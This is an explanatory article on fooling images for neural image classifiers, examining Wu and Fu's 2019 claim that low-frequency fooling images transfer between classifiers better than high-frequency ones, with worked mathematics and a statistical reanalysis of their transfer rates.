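# Low-frequency and high-frequency fooling images, and how far each depends on one classifier's decision boundaries

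## Decision boundaries, fooling images and spatial frequency

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a digital image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "starfish" or "teapot". A fooling image is an image that means nothing to people but that a classifier assigns to a chosen class with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune introduced the name in 2015. Some fooling images look like television static and others like soft blots of colour.

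Junde Wu and Rao Fu compared low-frequency and high-frequency fooling images in a 2019 preprint, *Generating adversarial examples in the harsh conditions* (one version lists only "Wujunde" as author). They reported that the low-frequency images mostly fool other classifiers too, while the high-frequency images mostly fool only the classifier used to generate them. They speculated that this difference arises from where the two kinds of image lie relative to classifiers' boundaries between classes.

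### Images as points, classifiers as scores

Many classifiers take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel has three values (red, green and blue), so an image is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. With these numbers as coordinates, every image of that size, whether a photograph or static, is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their points.

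For an image $x$, a classifier with $L$ classes computes $L$ scores, $f_1(x), \dots, f_L(x)$, and outputs the class with the highest one. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The classifier's confidence is $p_k$ for the winning class. It depends only on the differences between scores, since $p_i/p_j = e^{f_i - f_j}$.

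The decision boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is the set of points where their scores are equal, $f_i(x) = f_j(x)$. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) describes a space divided into regions of constant label, with neighbouring regions separated by a surface of one dimension fewer than the space. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) counts a tie as an active boundary only where the two tied classes score highest, because a tie between lower-scoring classes does not change the label. For example, if "starfish" and "teapot" tie at a score of 2 while "dog" scores 9, the label is "dog" on both sides of the tie.

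The distance from an image to the nearest boundary is its margin, as Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, defines it. One can also ask for the distance along particular directions only. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, write the margin of $x$ within a set of directions $\mathcal{S}$ as the length of the shortest change that flips the label:

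$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad F(x+\delta) \neq F(x)$$

A classifier's margin, the size of the smallest change to an input that changes the output label, can depend greatly on the directions in which the input is allowed to change. In one test, a network was trained on artificial data with 100 dimensions, only one of which carried information about the class. The median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction. It was 12.4 when the input could change in all the directions at right angles to that one, and 102 when it could change only within three of those directions picked at random.

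A classifier may label a fooling image with near certainty even when the image is very close to a decision boundary, because confidence does not measure margin, the distance to the boundary. In a two-class problem, a score gap of 7 gives a confidence of about 99.9%. If that gap shrinks by 70 for every unit of distance towards the boundary, the boundary is only 0.1 units away.

### Fooling images and adversarial examples

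To make a fooling image for a class $y$, Wu and Fu solve

$$I_f = \arg\max_I P(y \mid I)$$

where $P(y \mid I)$ is the classifier's confidence in $y$. They compute how the confidence responds to each pixel, nudge the pixels in the helpful direction, and repeat. Nothing in this formula ties the result to any photograph, so the search may end anywhere in the space.

An adversarial example is a real image that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The difference between the changed image and the original is called the perturbation. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) traces the discovery of adversarial examples to Szegedy and colleagues in 2014. An adversarial example is more constrained than a fooling image because it must also stay close to the original, usually so close that a person sees no difference.

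An adversarial example still contains nearly all of the original photograph, so a different classifier that the perturbation doesn't affect will normally give the correct label. A fooling image has no correct label, but a classifier with a fixed list of classes will still assign it to one of them, perhaps with low confidence.

A targeted attack on a classifier aims for one chosen wrong class, whereas a non-targeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Fooling images, as defined here, are always targeted, because the maker picks the class in advance and the image has no correct class that would make the others wrong.

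### Transfer from one classifier to another

The source model is the classifier used to optimise an image, and the test model is a different classifier used to test the finished image. Wu and Fu call them the "training victim model" and the "validation victim model", and much of the literature calls the source model a surrogate. For targeted attacks, the transfer rate is the share of images made on the source model that the test model also puts in the target class. If someone makes 100 "starfish" images on one network and another network labels 40 of them "starfish", the transfer rate is 40%. For non-targeted attacks, the rate is the share that the test model also puts in any wrong class.

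Targeted and non-targeted transfer rates are not comparable because they have different baselines. With 1,000 classes, a random label would match the target class one time in a thousand, so even a modest targeted transfer rate needs an explanation. The baseline for a non-targeted rate is higher. If a test model already mislabels a quarter of unaltered photographs, about a quarter of the adversarial examples will count as transferring even if the perturbation does nothing, unless the experimenters first discard the photographs that the test model gets wrong.

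Transfer lets attackers fool a system whose inner workings they cannot see. A fooling image transfers when its point lies inside the target class's region for both the source model and the test model, so transfer rates give information about how far the regions of separately trained networks overlap. Zhang and colleagues list explanations for why adversarial examples transfer, including that different models learn similar features, weights or boundaries. They also cite a finding that networks trained on ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs, do not have similar weights.

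### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is how quickly brightness or colour varies across an image. It is low for broad, smooth shapes and high for pixel-level noise. To measure it, one rewrites the image as a sum of wave patterns. The Fourier transform uses sines and cosines, while the closely related cosine transform uses only cosines. Both keep all the information in the image. *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties* (Field, 1987) gives the example of a row of 18 pixels, which 9 sine and 9 cosine amplitudes describe completely.

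A row of four pixels is enough to see the cosine transform at work. It has four patterns: a constant, one that changes sign once along the row, one that changes sign twice, and one that changes sign at every step. Take a smooth gradient with brightness values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and compare it with one row of a checkerboard whose squares are a single pixel wide, with values 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.3. Both rows have the same average, 0.5, which goes into the constant pattern. What remains divides up as follows, measured by squared amplitude:

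| Row of pixels | One sign change (lowest frequency) | Two sign changes | Three sign changes (highest frequency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 99.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Checkerboard: 0.7, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 | 14.6% | 0% | 85.4% |

A full image has such patterns both horizontally and vertically, and the same procedure applies. Squared amplitude is called power, and a plot of power against frequency is the image's power spectrum.

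Most images mix all frequencies, but a filter can keep some and remove the rest. *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research* shows this with three photographs of natural scenes. Keeping the low frequencies leaves a blurred picture of the large light and dark areas, while keeping the high ones leaves edges and fine texture. "Low-frequency" is therefore a matter of degree, and it describes an image's pattern, not its content, so a blurred photograph of a starfish and a meaningless orange smear are both low-frequency.

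### The power spectrum of natural images

Photographs of the natural world tend to have less amplitude at higher spatial frequencies. Field photographed six scenes in England and Greece, avoiding buildings and roads, and found that amplitude fell roughly as $1/f$ with frequency $f$, so power, which is amplitude squared, fell roughly as $1/f^2$. White noise, in which every pixel is random and independent of its neighbours, has a flat spectrum by definition.

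Field also explained why one might expect this rule. Suppose natural scenes look statistically alike from near and far because they contain objects at all distances. Stepping back from a scene moves its detail to higher frequencies, so the total power between $f$ and $2f$ should be the same for every $f$. In a two-dimensional image, the number of wave patterns in that band grows as $f^2$, so the power of each pattern must shrink as $1/f^2$ to keep the total constant.

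In an image 256 pixels wide, frequencies run from 1 to 128 cycles per picture, a range of seven doublings. Under an exact $1/f^2$ law, the highest doubling, from 64 to 128 cycles, contains one seventh of the power, or about 14%, compared with three quarters in white noise.

The rule is only approximate. Field named a field of grass and the night sky as scenes that need not obey it. Ruderman and Bialek, in *Statistics of Natural Images*, measured an exponent of 1.81 rather than 2 on photographs of woods in New Jersey, while *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) gives 2.0 ± 0.1 for patches of one savanna photograph. Randono (2025), in *Cloud Diffusion Part 1*, found a steeper fall, close to $1/f^3$, in STL10, a standard collection of small photographs. According to *Nature in motion*, the exponent for amplitude typically lies between 0.8 and 1.6, with an average near 1.2. The equivalent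 range for power is 1.6 to 3.2, with an average near 2.4. The exponent varies, but low frequencies dominate in all these measurements.

An image can match the power spectrum of natural images without depicting anything. Randono constructs random images, which he calls cloud noise, that follow the same power law as photographs but contain no objects. The spectrum also leaves out some of the statistical structure of photographs. Ruderman and Bialek found that the contrasts in their woodland pictures depart strongly from the bell curve that random noise of this kind would follow, even after they averaged over blocks of about a thousand pixels.

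### The natural image manifold

An image made of 150,528 random pixel values will almost always look like static. Photographs occupy a tiny, organised part of the space of possible images, and one can often move from one photograph to another in small steps that stay within that part. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of faces, where changing the expression or pose a little at a time produces a series of valid face images, although most points in the surrounding space are noise. The idea of a natural image manifold is meant to capture this structure. In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth curved surface of any number of dimensions, and the natural image manifold is the one on which all photographs are assumed to lie.

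The dimension of the image manifold is the number of independent ways in which a photograph can vary. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) used the distances between neighbouring images to estimate that ImageNet has between 26 and 43 dimensions, while the space around it has 150,528. The estimate may well be too low. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) notes that its own estimator runs low when a dataset has too few images, and mentions ImageNet as a possible case. Even if the true dimension were ten times the estimate, it would still be far below that of the surrounding space.

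No one has an equation for this surface, and there is good reason to think that no single smooth surface exists. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis* found that common image datasets fall into disconnected pieces, roughly one per class, and that for most datasets the pieces differ in dimension. According to *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026), real images also "concentrate near rather than exactly on such a manifold". The manifold is best treated as an idealisation, useful for saying that one image is more like a photograph than another if we also specify how to measure likeness.

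### The argument under study

Wu and Fu describe a high-frequency fooling image as a point that is in the target class but may be sensitive to differences between the boundaries of different models, and a low-frequency one as a point that is less so. Their reason is that low-frequency fooling images are "closer to the natural image manifold", where training has made the boundaries more robust. Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

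1. Low-frequency fooling images are closer to natural images than high-frequency fooling images are.
2. Because classifiers train on natural images, their boundaries are more robust there than around meaningless noise.
3. So low-frequency fooling images depend less on which classifier one uses. Replace one classifier with another trained for the same task, and the image is more likely to keep its label.

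The transfer rates that Wu and Fu measured are relevant to the conclusion, but they measured neither distance to the manifold nor margin, so both premises rest only on plausibility. Each premise also contains an ambiguous word. "Closer" might refer to distance in pixel space, similarity of power spectra, or similarity in the features a network computes, and an image could be close to photographs in one sense but far from them in another.

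"Robust" is the more troublesome word because it usually means that one classifier keeps its label when the image changes a little, whereas the conclusion requires two classifiers to give the same image the same label. Each classifier could keep its label for an orange smear under small changes, even if one labels it "starfish" and the other "pizza". Training on the correct labels of photographs helps classifiers agree about photographs, but a fooling image has no correct label. The argument therefore works only if being near photographs makes classifiers agree on the fooling image's label, and if that label is the target class rather than whatever the nearby photographs show.

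## How high-frequency and low-frequency fooling images are made

In *Universal, transferable and targeted adversarial attacks*, the later version of their preprint, Wu and Fu (2019) made nearly all their fooling images by gradient ascent on the classifier's confidence in the target class. Without restrictions, this search produces high-frequency noise. To get low-frequency images, they restricted the search in four ways and also tried a fifth method that uses no gradients. Their source model was VGG19, a widely used network from 2014, and their default target class was "starfish".

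### Gradient ascent on an image

The gradient of the confidence is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each value in the image. Each number is the rate at which the confidence rises when that value alone rises a little. The search runs as follows:

1. Start from an image $x_0$, for instance random noise.
2. Pass the image forward through the network to get the class scores and the confidence $p_y$ in the target class $y$.
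3. Work backwards through the layers with the chain rule of calculus to get the gradient $\nabla_x p_y$.
4. Move every pixel value a small step in its helpful direction: $x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta \nabla_x p_y(x_t)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.
5. Return to step 2, and stop once the confidence is high enough.

Because the confidence comes from the softmax, its gradient has the form

$$\nabla p_y = p_y \sum_{k \neq y} p_k (\nabla f_y - \nabla f_k)$$

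The factor $p_y$ makes the first steps tiny, since a network with 1,000 classes may start with a confidence of only 0.001 in the target. The subtraction lets the search succeed by lowering the scores of rival classes instead of raising the starfish score. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better-looking images by maximising the score itself. They were unsure whether this was because of the rival classes or because the softmax is harder to optimise through. Wu and Fu write their formula with the probability, but in the caption to a pair of starfish images they say that both maximise the layer before the softmax, so they may have used the score in practice.

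Feature visualisation is the same kind of search with a different purpose. Researchers use it to find out what a trained network, or one unit inside it, responds to. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) groups it with style transfer and DeepDream, a program that exaggerates the patterns a network detects in a picture. All of these methods optimise an input image against a trained network. Researchers who use feature visualisation want recognisable pictures, so the noise is a nuisance to them. *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, 2018) notes that plain gradient ascent leads to patterns like those of adversarial attacks, and that much later work went into suppressing them. Wu and Fu borrowed several of the resulting techniques.

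### Why the unrestricted search ends in noise

The finished image is the starting image plus a sum of gradients from many steps, so its frequencies can only come from those two sources. Gradients with a flat spectrum, like white noise, are enough to make the result look like static; they don't have to favour high frequencies. For a smooth shape to form, neighbouring pixels would have to change together, and nothing in step 4 makes them do so.

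Small unrelated changes also add up to a large effect. Suppose the starfish score has a slope of 0.01 for half of the pixel values and −0.01 for the other half, in no particular order. If each value moves by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. A person would see at most faint static, but the rise is about twice the score gap that gave near-certainty in the earlier two-class example.

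Measured gradients have proportionally more high-frequency energy than this flat-spectrum case, for reasons that are still partly unknown. Olah and colleagues wrote that they did not fully understand the high-frequency patterns, but that strided convolutions and pooling seemed to be an important part of the cause.

### Grid patterns from the network's structure

Wu and Fu base their explanation on two operations, convolution and pooling. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. The stride is the number of pixels from one position to the next, so a stride of 2 halves the resolution. Pooling also reduces the resolution. Max pooling replaces each block of pixels, usually 2 by 2, with its largest value, and average pooling replaces it with the mean.

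Computing a gradient runs these operations in reverse. The reverse of a convolution is a deconvolution, which spreads each point of a small grid over a patch of a larger one. Wu and Fu argue that every convolutional layer acts as a deconvolution during this backward pass, that two or three deconvolutions can produce a grid pattern, and that the many layers of a deep network amplify the grid into noise.

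They build on *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016), which traced the grid to uneven overlap between the patches. With a kernel 3 pixels wide and a stride of 2, the patches along one row start at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on, and each covers three pixels. Position 2 lies under two patches, position 3 under one, and position 4 under two. If every patch adds 1 to each pixel it covers, the values from position 2 onward are 2, 1, 2, 1 and so on. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so some pixels receive four times as much as others. The overlap is uneven whenever the kernel size is not a multiple of the stride.

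Odena and colleagues also showed the effect in gradients. They trained image generators against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator is trained using the discriminator's gradients. The generated images showed a strong pattern repeating every two pixels when the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, but only a very mild one when it had an ordinary first layer.

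But this mechanism can't operate in VGG19. All of its convolutions have a stride of 1, and its pooling blocks sit side by side without overlapping, so every pixel lies under as many patches as its neighbours, except at the edges of the image. Odena and colleagues found that deconvolutions with a stride of 1 are good at damping grid patterns, which contradicts Wu and Fu's claim that each layer magnifies them. The remaining candidate is max pooling, which Odena and colleagues suspected of causing a second, less regular kind of high-frequency noise.

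Max pooling could do this because, during backpropagation, it sends a block's whole gradient to the one pixel that held the largest value and nothing to the other three. If the gradient is 1, the block's values are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their average is 1/4, and a uniform block with that value would have a total squared amplitude of 4 × 1/16 = 1/4. The actual total is 1, so three quarters of it comes from differences between adjacent pixels. Average pooling would give all four pixels 1/4, with no differences between them.

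*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured the frequencies in gradients layer by layer. In ResNet50, a 50-layer network, the share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling step and dropped when average pooling was used instead. An untrained ResNet50 behaved much like the trained one, which points to the architecture rather than anything learned in training. The same jumps appeared in VGG16, which is VGG19 with three fewer layers, but the layers between its pooling steps made the gradient smoother. So Wu and Fu were right that the network's structure adds noise, but they attributed the noise in VGG19 to the wrong part of that structure.

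Muzellec and colleagues then filtered the high frequencies out of the gradients to improve saliency maps, which show how strongly a score depends on each pixel. On ResNet50, filtering improved the simplest such map from 0.18 to 0.28 on a measure of how well it identifies the pixels that matter. They also found that a filtered gradient predicts the network's response to a small change in the image almost as well as the full gradient does, and concluded that the high frequencies can be treated as noise.

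That conclusion doesn't carry over to fooling images. The search moves along the gradient itself, and one small step raises the confidence by about

$$\eta \|\nabla p_y\|^2 = \eta \sum_f |\hat g(f)|^2$$

where $\hat g(f)$ is the amplitude of the gradient at frequency $f$. Every frequency contributes according to its own power. A high-frequency component may be useless for explaining the classifier's decision and still do most of the work of fooling it.

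### High frequencies from what the network has learned

Pooling cannot be the only cause. Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, argue that convolutional networks also learn to rely on high frequencies. A pattern that occupies only a few pixels must spread over many frequencies (the Fourier uncertainty principle), so a kernel three pixels wide cannot single out a narrow band of low frequencies. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and computed adversarial perturbations for each network. The perturbations had more high-frequency content for networks with small kernels than for networks with kernels as wide as the image. This was true even of purely linear networks, which had no max pooling because taking a maximum is not a linear operation.

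In another experiment, they hid an artificial class signal in one frequency band and tested which linear networks could learn it. All of them learned the signal when it was in the low band. When it was in the high band, a deep network with small kernels reached 98.5% accuracy, while a fully connected network and a network with full-width kernels both stayed near 41%, about what such networks score without the signal. A network with small kernels whose weights varied by position reached only 55%. The bias therefore seems to require both using a small kernel and reusing it at every position.

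Perturbations made to fool vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and use almost no convolutions, had more low-frequency content than those made to fool ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50. The transformers were no harder to attack, and nearly every attack succeeded. The frequency content also depends on the training images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with little useful fine detail, it did not differ between architectures.

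A rival explanation, which depends on neither pooling nor small kernels, is that differentiating a function amplifies its fast variations in proportion to their frequency. For example, the derivative of $\sin(\omega t)$ is $\omega \cos(\omega t)$. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) therefore treats the gradient as a filter that favours high frequencies. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) applies a similar argument to networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and connects it to their grainy gradients. Here $\omega$ is how quickly a score fluctuates as the image changes, which differs from spatial frequency. The argument also applies to any differentiable classifier, so it cannot explain why changing the pooling method makes such a difference.

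Wu and Fu also reasoned that if the noise comes from the network's structure, low-frequency fooling images will not depend on that structure and should transfer better. They called this only "a plausible assumption", and it has two weaknesses. First, structural patterns are not always high-frequency, since Odena and colleagues found that deconvolutions at the coarse end of a network leave artefacts at lower frequencies. Second, networks share much of this structure. The four that Wu and Fu used as test models also contain max pooling and strided convolutions.

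The weights are a more likely explanation for why the noise is specific to VGG19. They determine which pixel has the largest value in each pooling block, and therefore where the gradient goes. If so, two networks with the same architecture but different weights would produce noise with a similar spectrum but a different arrangement of pixels.

### Optimising under random transformations

Wu and Fu call their first restriction transformation robustness. Before each step, they rotate, scale and jitter the image slightly, where to jitter means to shift it by a few pixels:

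$$I^{tr} = \arg\max_I P(y \mid T(I))$$

The transformation $T$ changes at random from step to step, so the search in effect maximises the average confidence over many transformed copies of the image.

Fine patterns suffer most from this. Suppose that a score responds to stripes at one exact position, and that the image shifts by −1, 0 or +1 pixel with equal probability. Stripes that repeat every $\lambda$ pixels then keep, on average, this fraction of their effect:

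$$\frac{1 + 2\cos(2\pi/\lambda)}{3}$$

That figure is 99.7% for broad stripes 64 pixels apart, one third for stripes 4 pixels apart, and minus one third for the finest possible stripes, 2 pixels apart, which therefore lower the score on average. Random shifts also cancel grid patterns tied to fixed positions in the network. Odena and colleagues saw this in DeepDream, where applying the network at a different position in each step reduced the artefacts.

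The restriction penalises high frequencies only indirectly. The formula has no frequency term, and a fine pattern is penalised only if moving it weakens its effect. If a network detects a fine texture wherever it appears, it will respond just as strongly after a shift, so the texture can remain in the image. Olah and colleagues found that even small transformations help a great deal. They used shifts of up to 16 pixels, changes of scale up to 5% and rotations up to 5 degrees. Wu and Fu give no ranges for their transformations.

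### Optimising in the Fourier basis

The next method, which Wu and Fu call decorrelation, adjusts a list $\theta$ of Fourier coefficients instead of the pixels:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta P(y \mid \mathcal{F}(\theta)), \qquad I^{dr} = \mathcal{F}(\theta^*)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ turns the coefficients into an image. Taken literally, the formula restricts nothing. Write $g$ for the gradient with respect to the pixels and $F$ for the transform as a matrix, normalised so that $FF^\top$ is the identity. A gradient step changes the coefficients by $\eta F^\top g$, and the image therefore changes by

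$$\eta F F^\top g = \eta g$$

This is exactly the step that ordinary gradient ascent takes on pixels. Any other normalisation would only change the step size.

The benefit comes from scaling the coefficients. Olah and colleagues scale them so that all frequencies have equal energy. Since the amplitude of photographs falls roughly as $1/f$, this amounts to multiplying each coefficient by $1/f$ before building the image. If $S$ is the diagonal matrix of these factors, the image is $FS\theta$ and one step changes it by

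$$\eta F S^2 F^\top g$$

The factor $1/f$ applies twice, once when the gradient passes back to the coefficients and once when the coefficients build the image, so the image's update at each frequency is scaled by $1/f^2$. If the raw gradient has equal amplitude at $f = 1$ and $f = 32$, the component at $f = 32$ changes 1/1024 as fast as the one at $f = 1$.

This calculation assumes plain gradient ascent. Olah and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that divides each coordinate's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. All coefficients then move at about the same rate, and the factor $1/f$ acts only once, when the coefficients build the image. The table gives the speed of each component relative to $f = 1$, for a raw gradient with equal amplitude at all frequencies:

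| Frequency (cycles per picture) | Plain ascent, no scaling | Plain ascent, scaled by 1/f | Adam, scaled by 1/f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 1 | 1/64 | 1/8 |
| 32 | 1 | 1/1024 | 1/32 |
| 112 | 1 | 1/12,544 | 1/112 |

Wu and Fu most likely copied the scaling of coefficients from *Feature Visualization*, but their preprint doesn't confirm it. They say that they follow that work, but the formula in both versions of the preprint includes only a Fourier transform, and the link to their code is a row of x's. An unscaled transform with plain gradient ascent would have reproduced their unrestricted noise, yet the images they made with the transform transferred far better than that noise. This suggests that they did more than the formula shows, though an optimiser such as Adam would also have made some difference without the scaling.

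Scaling slows changes at high frequencies but does not prevent them. Every image remains reachable, and the images with the highest confidence are the same as before, so scaling changes only the path that the optimization takes. Over the 2,560 steps that Olah and colleagues used, a component at $f = 32$ that the gradient always pushed the same way would move two and a half times as far as the component at $f = 1$ moves in a single step. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the method leads to different images or only reaches the same ones faster, but they saw fewer high-frequency patterns even with every other restriction switched off.

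Wu and Fu also combined this method with random transformations:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta P(y \mid T(\mathcal{F}(\theta))), \qquad I^{tr\&dr} = \mathcal{F}(\theta^*)$$

The transformations change which images count as good, which indirectly penalizes high frequencies, and the scaling slows the growth of fine detail during the search. Olah and colleagues found that combining the two improved their pictures further. However, a fine texture that the network detects at any position could still emerge if the search ran long enough.

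### Drawing the image with a CPPN

A compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, is a small neural network that takes the position of a pixel and outputs its colour. Running it at every position draws a complete image. In the gradient-trained version, Wu and Fu leave the pixels alone and adjust the CPPN's weights $w$:

$$w^* = \arg\max_w P(y \mid \mathrm{CPPN}_w(M_p)), \qquad I^{gcppn} = \mathrm{CPPN}_{w^*}(M_p)$$

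where $M_p$ is the map of pixel positions. The gradient passes back through VGG19 to the pixels, as before, and then on through the CPPN to its weights.

This restricts the search far more than the other methods do. A CPPN with two inputs, three hidden layers of 20 units each and three outputs for colour has 963 adjustable numbers, counting one additive constant per unit, while the image has 150,528. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the pixels with respect to the weights, a small gradient step changes the image by about $\eta J J^\top g$. The image can therefore move in at most 963 independent directions at each step, and any part of the noisy gradient $g$ outside them has no effect.

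*Interactive CPPNs in GLSL* (2018) likewise reports that optimising a CPPN's weights instead of pixels allows smooth, high-resolution images. The frequency of the image depends on the weights as well as the architecture, so Wu and Fu's claim that it depends only on the architecture, with simpler networks giving lower frequencies, is too strong. Even a CPPN with a single unit that computes $\sin(wx)$ draws finer stripes as the weight $w$ grows, and nothing stops gradient ascent from increasing $w$. A small CPPN makes random static nearly impossible, but it only makes fine stripes and sharp edges less likely, since it can still draw them with large enough weights.

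None of Wu and Fu's methods excludes high frequencies entirely. To do that, one would start from a smooth image and remove every component above a cut-off frequency from each gradient step, much as Muzellec and colleagues do for saliency maps.

The last method, from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's 2015 work, also draws images with CPPNs but evolves the CPPNs without gradients. Wu and Fu give no formula for it. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of CPPNs, makes randomly altered copies, and retains those whose images the classifier assigns to the target class with higher confidence. Evolution can add units and connections as well as change weights, so the complexity of the images has no fixed limit. High frequencies are again possible but discouraged, this time because a CPPN tends to draw regular patterns and has to change a lot to draw finer detail.

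This method tests the architectural account because the search never computes a gradient, so deconvolution and max pooling cannot add noise to the image on a backward pass. If such noise were the only thing that kept fooling images from transferring, the evolved images should have transferred well. Wu and Fu measured transfer rates of 0% to 1% for them, no better than for unrestricted noise.

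## The 2019 experiment on which fooling images transfer

Wu and Fu made "starfish" images on VGG19 by unrestricted gradient ascent and by each of the five restricted methods. They tested 100 randomly chosen images from each method on five other classifiers. The unrestricted images hardly ever transferred. Images from four of the restricted methods usually did, but those from the fifth, the evolved CPPN images, almost never did.

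Four of the test models were well-known networks: Inception-v3, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet. The other was Clarifai, a commercial service that labels images. Its users cannot see its training data, structure or weights, so it comes closest to the situation of an attacker who faces an unknown system. Wu and Fu chose "starfish" because few other objects look like one, which makes it unlikely that a network gives the label by accident. These are the transfer rates they reported:

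| Method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gradient ascent | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Random transformations | 67% | 79% | 74% | 76% | 51% |
| Fourier basis | 72% | 76% | 83% | 75% | 62% |
| Transformations and Fourier basis | 78% | 81% | 78% | 83% | 67% |
| Gradient-trained CPPN | 96% | 94% | 91% | 93% | 86% |
| Evolved CPPN | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

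The rates in the Clarifai column may be too high to compare with the rest. Wu and Fu define a success as an image that receives the target label, but when they introduce their first examples, they write that Clarifai put the low-frequency images in "targeted or related classes". They do not say whether they also counted related labels as successes in the final Clarifai rates.

The unrestricted images did slightly better than chance, with 5 successes in 400 showings to the four networks. Labels drawn at random from 1,000 classes would give 0.4 successes on average. But if all four networks saw the same 100 images, a single image could account for four of the five successes.

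### Which differences exceed sampling error

A rate measured on 100 images is uncertain by several percentage points. If two methods have rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ images, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

A gap between two rates is statistically significant at the usual 95% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 12 percentage points when both rates are near 75% and $n = 100$.

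The gap between the unrestricted images and the four successful methods is far larger than this. It is smallest on Clarifai, where it is still 51% against 0%, or about ten standard errors.

The gradient-trained CPPN also beats the next-best method by 18 points on Inception-v3, 13 on ResNet-18, 10 on DenseNet and 19 on Clarifai, and each gap exceeds its margin of error. On ResNet-50, its 8-point lead over the Fourier basis is within the margin of error, which is a little over 9 points.

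The experiment gives no good evidence for ranking random transformations, the Fourier basis and the combination of the two. Comparing each pair of methods on five test models gives fifteen comparisons, and only one gap, 67% against 51% on Clarifai, is significant at the 95% level. Chance alone would produce about one such gap in fifteen comparisons, so the experiment does not show that adding transformations to the Fourier basis helps.

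These calculations treat the 100 images as independent draws, but all of them share one target class and one source model, and searches that start from different noise may end in similar pictures. The margins therefore apply only to repeats of the experiment with new starfish images from VGG19. Changing the target class, for example to "teapot", or the source model could shift the rates by much more than 12 points.

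### The evolved CPPN images

Wu and Fu list the evolved CPPN among the methods that restrict high frequencies, and they describe its images as low-frequency in the caption to their examples. These images succeeded in one of 500 showings. Wu and Fu comment only that the restricted methods "generally perform better" than unrestricted ascent, and they leave the evolved images out of everything that follows.

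Both CPPN methods draw the image with the same kind of small network, but one method's images transferred at 91% to 96% while the other's failed to. Drawing an image with a CPPN is therefore not enough to make it transfer.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, who invented the method, ran an earlier test that is useful for comparison. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), they evolved images on AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Their algorithm works on all 1,000 classes at once and stores the best CPPN found so far for each. A mutated copy replaces the stored CPPN in any class where AlexNet has higher confidence in the copy's image. The CPPNs start without hidden units, so the first images are simple.

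After 5,000 generations, the median confidence over all classes was 88.11%, slightly higher than AlexNet's median of 86.7% for photographs that it labels correctly. Evolving the pixel values directly, without a CPPN, gave a median of only 21.59% on ImageNet after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes did get an image with at least 99% confidence.

Nguyen and colleagues then showed the CPPN images to other networks. The results, in *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), come from 1,000 images per source network:

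| Source and test networks | Images with the same top label on both |
|---|---|
| Same architecture, different random starting weights | 62.8% and 65.9% (one figure per direction) |
| GoogLeNet images shown to AlexNet | 20.7% |
| AlexNet images shown to GoogLeNet | 17.3% |

The test with a shared architecture isolates the effect of the weights, because the two networks were trained the same way and differed only in their random initial weights. More than a third of the images still changed label. Only 5.0% and 7.2% of the images had the same label with at least 99% confidence on both networks, and where the labels did agree, the source network was more confident in over 95% of cases. Changing the architecture reduced agreement to about a fifth. Evolved images therefore depend heavily on the particular classifier, but far from completely, since chance agreement is around 0.1%.

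A fifth is also much more than Wu and Fu found, which was no successes in 100 evolved images. Luck doesn't explain the difference, because if the true transfer rate of their images had been 17%, the probability of getting no successes would have been below one in 100 million.

The choice of class may explain part of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues averaged over 1,000 classes, and transfer rates could easily vary by class. Suppose the images for 200 classes always transfer and those for the other 800 never do. The average is then 20%, but an experimenter who tests one class at random will find 0% four times out of five. "Starfish" may be a class whose evolved images rarely transfer. The two experiments also count slightly different things, because both networks can give an image the same top label without that label being the class it was evolved for.

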